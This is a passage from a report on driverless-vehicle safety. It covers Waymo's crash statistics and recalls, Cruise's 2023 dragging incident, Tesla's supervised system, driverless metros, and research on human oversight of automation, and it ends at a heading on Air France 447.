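*q* × *h* > *s*

The car should stop when *qh* > *s*, where *q* is the chance that a suspected hazard is real, *h* is the chance of a crash if it is real and the car drives on, and *s* is the chance that stopping causes a crash. Suppose that *h* is one half. On a quiet street, *s* might be 1 in 100,000, so the car should stop if *q* is above 1 in 50,000. In the fast lane of a motorway, *s* might be 1 in 100, so the car should stop only if *q* is above 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why one fixed level of caution cannot suit both roads.

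To estimate *s*, the car needs information about what is behind it, whether there is a shoulder, and whether stopping would block a fire station. If it is stopping because it cannot interpret the street, it may also be bad at choosing where to stop. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without a crash. For example, a car that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death that a count of its collisions would not include.

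### An officer at a red light

Suppose a police officer at a junction waves a car through a red light. According to the Swedish driving-theory site ikorkort.nu, an officer's signals take precedence over traffic lights, followed by road signs and then the general rules. The Luxembourg Police add that officers can also give orders by speaking or by displaying a sign on a police vehicle. The law is fairly simple, but applying it takes many more judgements.

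| Kind of judgement | What the car has to work out |
|---|---|
| Perception | Is this person directing traffic or trying to cross the road? |
| Perception | Does the person have the authority to direct traffic? (In Sweden, customs officials and escorts for wide loads do too.) |
| Perception | Does the gesture mean "go", and is it for this car or the one in the next lane? |
| Prediction | Will drivers on the other road, who have a green light, stop for the officer? |
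| Prediction | Will the officer stay put while the car passes? |
| Prediction | Will pedestrians follow the officer or their own signal? |
| Rules | Does the officer's signal outrank the red light? |
| Rules | Which rules still apply, such as giving way to someone already on the crossing? |
| Rules | When does the permission end? |

Aviation also requires judgements about other people, but pilots and controllers make all of them, not the autoland system. The pilots tune the receiver to the right beam, and the controller addresses each flight by its call sign. When the controller at Austin made a mistake, the FedEx crew noticed it.

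Machines can already make some of the judgements in the table. In 2019 Salon reported on a video of a Waymo car that waited at a junction until an officer signalled it to proceed. The traffic light was out of order, so the officer was not contradicting it. In 2024 Waymo said that its cars respond to officers' hand signals and that the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed on a closed course that they recognise officers' instructions. A closed-course test shows that the cars have this ability, but it does not measure how often they make mistakes on real streets.

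Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, measured error rates for recognising the gesture itself. Their program classifies about two seconds of video at a time as one of eight standard Chinese police gestures or as "no gesture". It was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for a constant output of "no gesture". Its "forward" classifications were wrong about 6.5% of the time.

"Stop" had the lowest score of any gesture. The program misclassified 8.5% of the "stop" clips as "no gesture", which the paper treats as less serious than misclassifying them as an order to move. That ranking is reasonable when the light is red, but at a green light a car that missed the signal would carry on towards the officer. The program's average score across the gestures was 81% in simulated low light, compared with 92% in the main test, although the low-light test used only three videos and may have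 differed in other ways.

These figures cover one row of the table. Everyone in the videos was an officer, so the program never had to tell officers from pedestrians, who also gesture at cars. In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) sorted pedestrians' gestures into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "none" with 87% accuracy. But a pedestrian's "go" is an offer and does not override a red light, so recognising the movement is not enough. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software should separately estimate how confident it is about the gesture and about the person's authority, and use both estimates when deciding whether to move.

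### Driverless metros

A metro train has the advantages of both vehicles, since it follows a prepared path like a landing aircraft and can stop like a car. At GoA4, the highest grade of metro automation, trains run unattended. The rails steer the train, so the computer mainly controls speed and doors. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and a central control system keeps trains apart. If one train stops, the system can hold the next one back, whereas nobody can hold back the traffic behind a stopped car.

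*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a brief by the international public transport association UITP, reports that 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line at the end of 2023. These lines totalled 2,279 kilometres, or 11% of the world's metros. Another study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted only 1,686 kilometres, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. The first line opened in 1981, so the technology has had more than forty years to spread.

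Even so, the spread of automated metros has been hard to predict. In its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), UITP counted 1,026 kilometres of automated metro as of 2018 and expected the length to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan. UITP's later figures show that it slightly more than doubled. An earlier forecast, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, was too low.

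There is less published evidence on the safety of automated metros than on their scale. UITP says automated metros carry millions of passengers "safely and reliably", but it represents the industry, and its 2025 brief contains no accident rates. Decades of service in dozens of cities make the claim believable. A low accident rate would still not show how much of the safety came from automation, because metros with drivers also run on separate tracks. The most useful comparison would be between driverless and driver-operated lines with the same barriers and platform doors.

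A stopped train can be dangerous too, because passengers may get out and walk along the track. In 2025 UITP published a report on "spontaneous evacuation" from GoA4 lines.

Driverless metros have spread to many cities without having to generalise much, because each new line comes with its own barriers and control system. Converting an old line is a large project, and Community of Metros' *Research* lists platform doors, staffing and emergency management among the things an operator has to plan. A city could also fence off a few lanes for driverless cars, but if it fenced off every street, people could not cross the road or reach the shops. A more modest option is to give cars better information. Tandon and colleagues describe an American government scheme that publishes lane closures and detours in a form computers can read, though its coverage is limited.

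### From cockpits to cars

*The challenges of partially automated driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016), the best-known comparison of automation in cockpits and cars, is mainly about the people who supervise the machine. Summarising its argument on his website, Norman (2016) wrote that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, and that they have less time and training than pilots to deal with a failure. He wrote that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice and understand a problem, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 900 feet. Pilots can take minutes to do the same, but they usually have that long at cruising height.

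Pilots and drivers differ much less in how long they have to respond when the aircraft is landing. At Munich the pilots noticed the deviation about six seconds before touchdown, which is less time than Norman says a driver needs. Landing in thick fog relies on fail-operational systems because pilots have so little time to respond. Aviation's experience therefore supports Norman's warning about relying on people at short notice, even though his example comes from the cruise.

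The paper wrongly described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a fight for control between the crew and the automation. Norman later published a correction, after the safety expert John Lauber pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and slow to clear the trees. Norman said the paper's conclusions did not depend on this example, which is fair because the research on attention is separate from the crash.

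Later work has mostly built on the comparison. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, worked towards minimum training standards for drivers of partly automated cars. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* applies aviation research on vigilance, complacency and fading skills to cars. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argued that official levels of automation are a liability for designers and regulators.

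Antonello De Galicia, a safety engineer who had moved from Airbus to Jaguar Land Rover, was more doubtful. "It's not comparable", he was quoted as saying in Shift Magazine (2021). Sadek (2024), in *Keep the Driver in Driverless Cars*, used aviation to explain how a highly automated industry can keep the public's trust. But aviation earned that trust with pilots on board, so its example is weak evidence of whether people will trust a vehicle with nobody at the controls.

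*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) makes a more technical comparison, matching categories of automatic landing with levels of driving automation. It also draws on aviation's method of dividing the permitted risk of a failed landing among its possible causes. The method suits the problem of locating a car, because engineers can measure position errors in both cars and aircraft and set limits for them. It is harder to apply to a misread gesture, which has no natural unit of error.

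Driverless cars may still succeed, but the record of automatic landing is weak evidence that they will. Autopilots show that a machine can follow a well-marked path very reliably while other people keep the path clear and well marked. Staying in a lane on a good motorway is a similar task, but responding to a police officer directing traffic at a red light is not. The methods also differ. *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering* (2020) contrasted control based on the laws of physics with self-driving cars, which learn from huge collections of road scenes, and noted that some of the cars' worst failures came in situations missing from their training.

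The opposite conclusion, that driving is too hard for machines, is also mistaken. A robotaxi company can choose its operating domain, so it does not have to solve every driving problem before it starts. A difficult scene may also add little risk if it is rare and most mistakes in it are harmless. Suppose a car meets an officer directing traffic on one trip in 5,000, misreads the officer one time in 50, and injures someone in one out of every 100 such mistakes:

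1/5,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1 injury in 25 million trips

Human drivers also misread traffic officers, so a car can be safer than they are without being perfect. A city contains many kinds of difficult scene, and aircraft autopilots provide no data on how often a car meets each one or how badly it handles it. Those figures have to come from driving.

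## What happened as driverless cars moved to new places and conditions

Waymo has the longest published record of driving without a person at the wheel. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It now runs more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Because the company publishes its miles and crashes separately for five areas, outsiders can check whether its results carried over from one city to the next.

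### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those five areas with no human driver. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares their number of crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash, whoever caused it.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
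|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not uncertainty in the human rate. The top row could still change because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it receives the police report, and some reports arrive late.

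The reductions vary a great deal by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the other driver probably causes most of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe rear-end crashes of several companies' driverless cars and found that the cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. A car can do little about the driver behind it, so these crashes may be hard to reduce further.

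### How the human benchmark works

A fair comparison needs a human crash rate for the same kind of driving. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways. They then allow for where in each city the robotaxis go:

benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles) × (human crash rate)

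Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, the human benchmark adjusted for where the fleet drives is 4.8. A fleet with 1 crash per million miles is 79% below that benchmark, but 64% below the city average. The adjustment is reasonable, since busy streets are more dangerous, but it makes the result depend on good estimates of how much people drive on each street.

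Waymo also raises the human injury rate because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries in this way, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

The comparison also has to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the total miles people drive would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

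The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mostly be due to automatic emergency braking. Insurance data considerably weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million driverless miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

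Many robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and calculated that this explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reason to think that empty cars account for only a small part of the overall reduction in injury crashes.

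### Who has checked the figures

Most of this research comes from Waymo. Its employees wrote the two main peer-reviewed studies, which covered 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, introduced the breakdown by type of crash. The insurer Swiss Re led the research on claims, but three of the six people who wrote its first paper also worked on the Waymo studies. Waymo releases the underlying data, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

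The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, the researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police.

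Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses differ more on individual cities. IIHS put the reduction in San Francisco at 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. They measured different outcomes, and Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that Californian police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look safer. But the same problem should affect Los Angeles, where IIHS found a 71% reduction, so missing records can't be the whole explanation.

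The IIHS study ends in 2024. Waymo drove more than 80% of its 271 million miles after that, as it moved into most of its present cities. No independent study of comparable quality covers those miles yet. David Harkey, the head of IIHS, said the federal data were not good enough to keep monitoring a large expansion.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically useful result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in the RAND calculation, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles. That rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

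Waymo would almost meet RAND's simplest test if it had covered this distance without a fatal crash, but it has been involved in at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so Waymo's record has to include this one for the two to be comparable.

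Waymo also cites a simulation in which its software replaced human drivers in real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for familiar kinds of fatal crash, but simulating crashes between human drivers doesn't test for new kinds of mistake the software might make.

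### Results in five cities

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

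Waymo looks much better in San Francisco than in Los Angeles in the last column mostly because the human benchmark differs between the two cities. Its own crash rates there are fairly close. Waymo's own crash rate is a better measure of how well the cars coped with new cities, and it varies far less than the human rate. If Waymo's true rate were identical in all five areas, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in five.

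San Francisco strongly affects the pooled reduction of 82%, because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 30% of the miles. The reduction in the other four areas is about 73%.

Small samples can also make driverless cars look safer or more dangerous in a new city than they are. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had barely started operating. Waymo now reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the distance its cars have driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

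### Conditions that the averages hide

For most other kinds of widening, Waymo publishes no separate crash rates.

| Change | What Waymo has done | Separate crash results |
|---|---|---|
| Further cities | Opened in about 15 American cities | For five areas |
| Motorways | Carried the public from late 2025 | None; the tables cover other roads only |
| Airports | Serves several, including Phoenix | None |
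| Night | Carries passengers at all hours | None |
| Rain | Drives in rain but pauses for some storms | None |
| Snow | Had no appreciable snow in the cities compared | None |
| Other countries | Began testing in London and collecting data in Tokyo | None |

As with landings in gusts, a pooled rate can hide a weakness in one condition. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could come from a fleet that does equally well in all weather, or from a fleet that has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 2.0 in heavy rain, with heavy rain on 5% of the miles. In a city with heavy rain on 30% of the miles, the second fleet's rate would rise to about 1.0. Human drivers also crash more in the rain, so the fleet might still be safer than they are, but no one could predict by how much from the pooled figure.

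There is even less evidence from abroad. *Több ezer önvezető autót hívnak vissza*, a 2026 report by Vezess, says that testing in London began in April and that one of the cars drove through a police cordon. A person was driving at the time, so the incident doesn't show how the software performs. Waymo planned to start in Tokyo with human drivers collecting data, according to a news report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

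### Motorway construction zones

In Waymo's first months of carrying the public on motorways, some of its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six such cases in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted motorway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that seven cars did much the same in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and that Waymo suspended motorway driving everywhere the next day.

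Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Neither cause is specific to Phoenix, so restricting the cars there left cars elsewhere exposed. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recall of 3,871 vehicles meant updating their software. It began installing the update on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

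### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains how the fault arose. The software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The update made this normally helpful feature dangerous, because a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off. By then the driving system had covered more than 100 million miles.

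Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a letter, which an NHTSA official cited in an email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to The Robot Report, five of these happened after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem.

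The problem continued after the November update. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate, and that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix.

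The fix was incomplete but may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the fix is much longer and the fleet has been growing. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if the rate per mile had dropped. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is also hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

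These violations don't appear in the crash tables, because the cars hit nobody. A fleet can repeatedly break a rule that protects children and still have an excellent injury record. The tables would show the danger only after a child was hurt.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*, the company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. Braking that hard probably prevented worse injuries, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school.

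### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and slowed the car but still drove it into the water. The flood swept the car away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the same fault could occur on any of the higher-speed roads Waymo's cars used, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles.

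As with the school buses, the car had detected the hazard but responded badly. More training in recognising water would not have been enough, because the software also needed a better rule for responding to it.

Waymo had no complete fix ready, so it limited where its cars could drive, changing their maps and using weather information to keep them off faster roads when flooding was likely. This depended on knowing about a flood in advance. In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a warning, and an empty car got stuck for about an hour. A passenger in another car told a local newspaper that it had stopped in water or on flooded ground three times. Once, it took the deeper of two lanes, although other cars were getting through the shallower one more easily, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash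 floods* (2026).

In San Francisco in November, a car made the opposite mistake by stopping in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, where it blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several other cars also got stuck, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping too readily is much safer than driving into a flood, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of judging whether a stretch of water is shallow enough to cross.

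### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

The software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that the pedestrian was under the car. It was supposed to pull over out of the traffic lane after a side impact, so the car drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

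Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it is usually right after a minor bump. But it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car. The software didn't check this reliably, so pulling over made the accident worse.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay still after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven only a few million miles without drivers, so testing on that scale would probably not have revealed the problem. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed, and the fix never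 had a long trial on public roads.

Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. This matters for the other crash statistics too, because they all begin with reports written by the companies. Waymo argues on its page that NHTSA's power to investigate makes it very unlikely that serious crashes are missing from Waymo's record. NHTSA had the same power when Cruise filed its false report, although the truth came out within weeks.

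### Tesla's different route

Waymo removed the human driver in a small area and then added places, whereas Tesla first sold a Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for use on most roads in North America with the car's owner watching and ready to take over. In June 2025 Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee in the car.

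Tesla's approach exposes its software to a wide range of roads and weather, but the results reflect the software and the driver together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 10,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and drivers correct 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The cars would then crash once every million miles, but without drivers the same software would crash a hundred times as often.

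Federal investigations show some of the situations in which the combination of software and driver has failed. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering the wrong lane. The 2.9 million figure is the number of vehicles equipped with the system, so neither investigation gives a failure rate.

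Tesla and Waymo are hard to compare for several other reasons. Tesla's supervised miles include many on motorways, where crashes are rarer, while Waymo's crash tables exclude motorway miles. Companies must also report more kinds of crash for driverless systems than for Level 2 systems. Tesla long asked NHTSA to withhold the written descriptions of its taxis' crashes, which made it difficult to tell what the cars had done. Only Waymo gives researchers its driverless mileage, and IIHS said in July 2026 that it was impossible to know how often the other companies' vehicles crashed. Neither the number of Tesla taxi crashes nor Tesla's supervised record can therefore show whether its taxis are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

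### How well one city predicted the next

Waymo's figures show 165 injury crashes in 241.6 million miles across its first three areas, Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, or 0.68 per million miles. At that rate, its cars would have had about 14 injury crashes in Austin and 6 in Atlanta, but they had 11 and 7.

The human injury crash rates carried over less well than Waymo's. The average human benchmark for the first three areas would predict about 32 injury crashes over Waymo's distance in Atlanta, but Atlanta's own benchmark gives about 56. The test isn't a true forecast, because much of the driving in the first cities took place after Waymo had opened in the next two. Even so, Waymo's injury rate in the first cities was a good guide to its rate in the next two.

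Waymo carried over its whole process for opening a city, and the software is only one part of that process. The company chooses each city and the streets it will serve there. Its cars drive on roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and people drive or supervise the cars before passengers ride without a human driver. The crash tables count only driverless miles, so they leave out this preparation and can't show how the software would perform in a city where Waymo had skipped it.

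Waymo took about four years to open its first four areas and about two more to open the other eleven, which suggests that each new city now needs less new engineering. More money and more cars could explain some of the faster pace, and Waymo does not publish how many hours of mapping or testing each city needed.

New conditions have been harder to predict than new cities. Waymo had run driverless taxis for about five years when it opened its motorway service to the public, but it suspended motorway driving about six months later. The flood in San Antonio exposed a weakness that, according to the recall report, had been in Waymo's software since March 2022. Snow will be a bigger change than motorways or floods, because it can hide lane markings, interfere with sensors and make the car slower to stop. None of the five areas gets much snow, so there is no crash rate from which to predict how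 the cars will perform in their first winter in a snowy city.

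## Whether human oversight covers what the machine cannot do

Companies and regulators often rely on people to handle situations that an autonomous system may meet in service but hasn't been shown to handle. A driverless taxi that can't make sense of a street can stop and ask a person in an office, and an airliner carries two pilots who can take the controls at any moment. Whether people can handle these situations depends on the job they have, and "human oversight" covers at least four jobs.

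| Role | What the person must notice | What they must understand | What they must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitor (a Level 2 driver, or a pilot during an automatic landing) | An error that nothing announces | What the machine should be doing at that moment | Correct it by hand | A second or two in a car; about six seconds at Munich |
| Standby driver or pilot (a Level 3 driver, or a pilot resting in the cruise) | A request to take over | The whole situation, starting from nothing | Drive or fly | Several seconds in a car; often minutes in the cruise |
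| Remote assistant | A question on a screen | One scene, as the car's cameras show it | Answer, or suggest a path | As long as the car can safely wait |
| Supervisor of many vehicles | A pattern across the fleet | Which vehicles need help first, and whether they share a problem | Set priorities, call in staff or stop the service | Minutes, while the queue grows |

A person monitoring the system has to work out when to act as well as how, because no alarm signals when to step in. A standby driver gets an alarm but has no current picture of the road. A remote assistant has an easier job, because the car sends a question along with a picture and does the driving itself, but the assistant knows little about the street beyond what is on the screen. A person's role can also change without warning. Pilots in the cruise, for example, monitor the autopilot until it disconnects and then have to fly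 the plane themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case against relying on such people takes up only a few pages. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. The core of the argument is:

1. Designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, and they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate.
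2. The operator's remaining work is to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People keep the skill and the knowledge by using them, and they build the picture by controlling the process. Automation takes away the occasion for all three.
5. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary control.
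6. Automation therefore gives the operator a job that only someone still in control could do well.

If a company installs a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also held that people, however motivated, cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

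The last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air cannot shut down, so a well-practised crew may have to stabilise it. If a failure leaves only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge argued that if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. At Amsterdam the autopilot did this by raising the nose to make up for the missing thrust.

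*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures, which also work only because people adapt them. One example is the Qantas crew who declined to pump fuel into a leaking wing.

The logic is persuasive, but it shows only the direction of each effect. Experiments are needed to measure how fast attention fades and how much skill people lose.

### Watching a machine that usually works

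The half-hour limit comes from work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse. "Impossible" is too strong, since they still caught more than 70% of the jumps at the end, but a monitor who misses a quarter of the failures is a poor final safeguard.

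Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 volunteers track a target and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. For one group, the system corrected the same share of faults throughout. For the other, the share alternated between 88% and 56% every ten minutes. The group with the constant share caught about a third of the missed faults, while the other group caught about four-fifths. When volunteers had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the missed faults.

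The volunteers could therefore see the faults, but they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere. Because this is a sensible response to a system that seems dependable, it is hard to train people out of it. Even in the better setting, the volunteers missed one fault in eight. An airline pilot may go years without seeing an autopilot fail, so the effect could well be stronger in airline service.

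In Endsley and Kiris (1995), volunteers made route decisions for a car with a computer whose role ranged from none to full control, until the computer failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to make the next one themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant.

### How long drivers take to take over

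Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that the drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers were faster when the danger was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or another device.

The average time drivers need to take back control is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take back control when they felt ready, with no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if the driver had been reading, but the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At that speed a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Some of those drivers would have been quicker in an emergency, but a system that gives every driver ten seconds must still be designed for those who need longer.

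A driver can also have a hand on the wheel without having understood the road. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those who had seven, but handled the car worse.

A human supervisor who is paying attention may still fail to step in when the automation fails. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a car on a test track while it steered itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal an object in the lane, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, hit it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and they were looking at the object, but many had come to expect the car to deal with it.

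### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that manual skill and knowledge would decay. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with the automation partly or fully switched off. Their instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising a failed instrument.

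On this evidence, having pilots occasionally fly by hand would practise the wrong part of the job unless they also had to navigate and diagnose faults without the computer. The sample was small. These pilots had also learned to fly before they learned to manage a flight computer, so a later generation might do worse at both hand-flying and the other tasks. Bainbridge raised the same worry in 1983 about automated plants, where the first people to monitor them were relying on skills from their days as manual operators.

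### Air France 447

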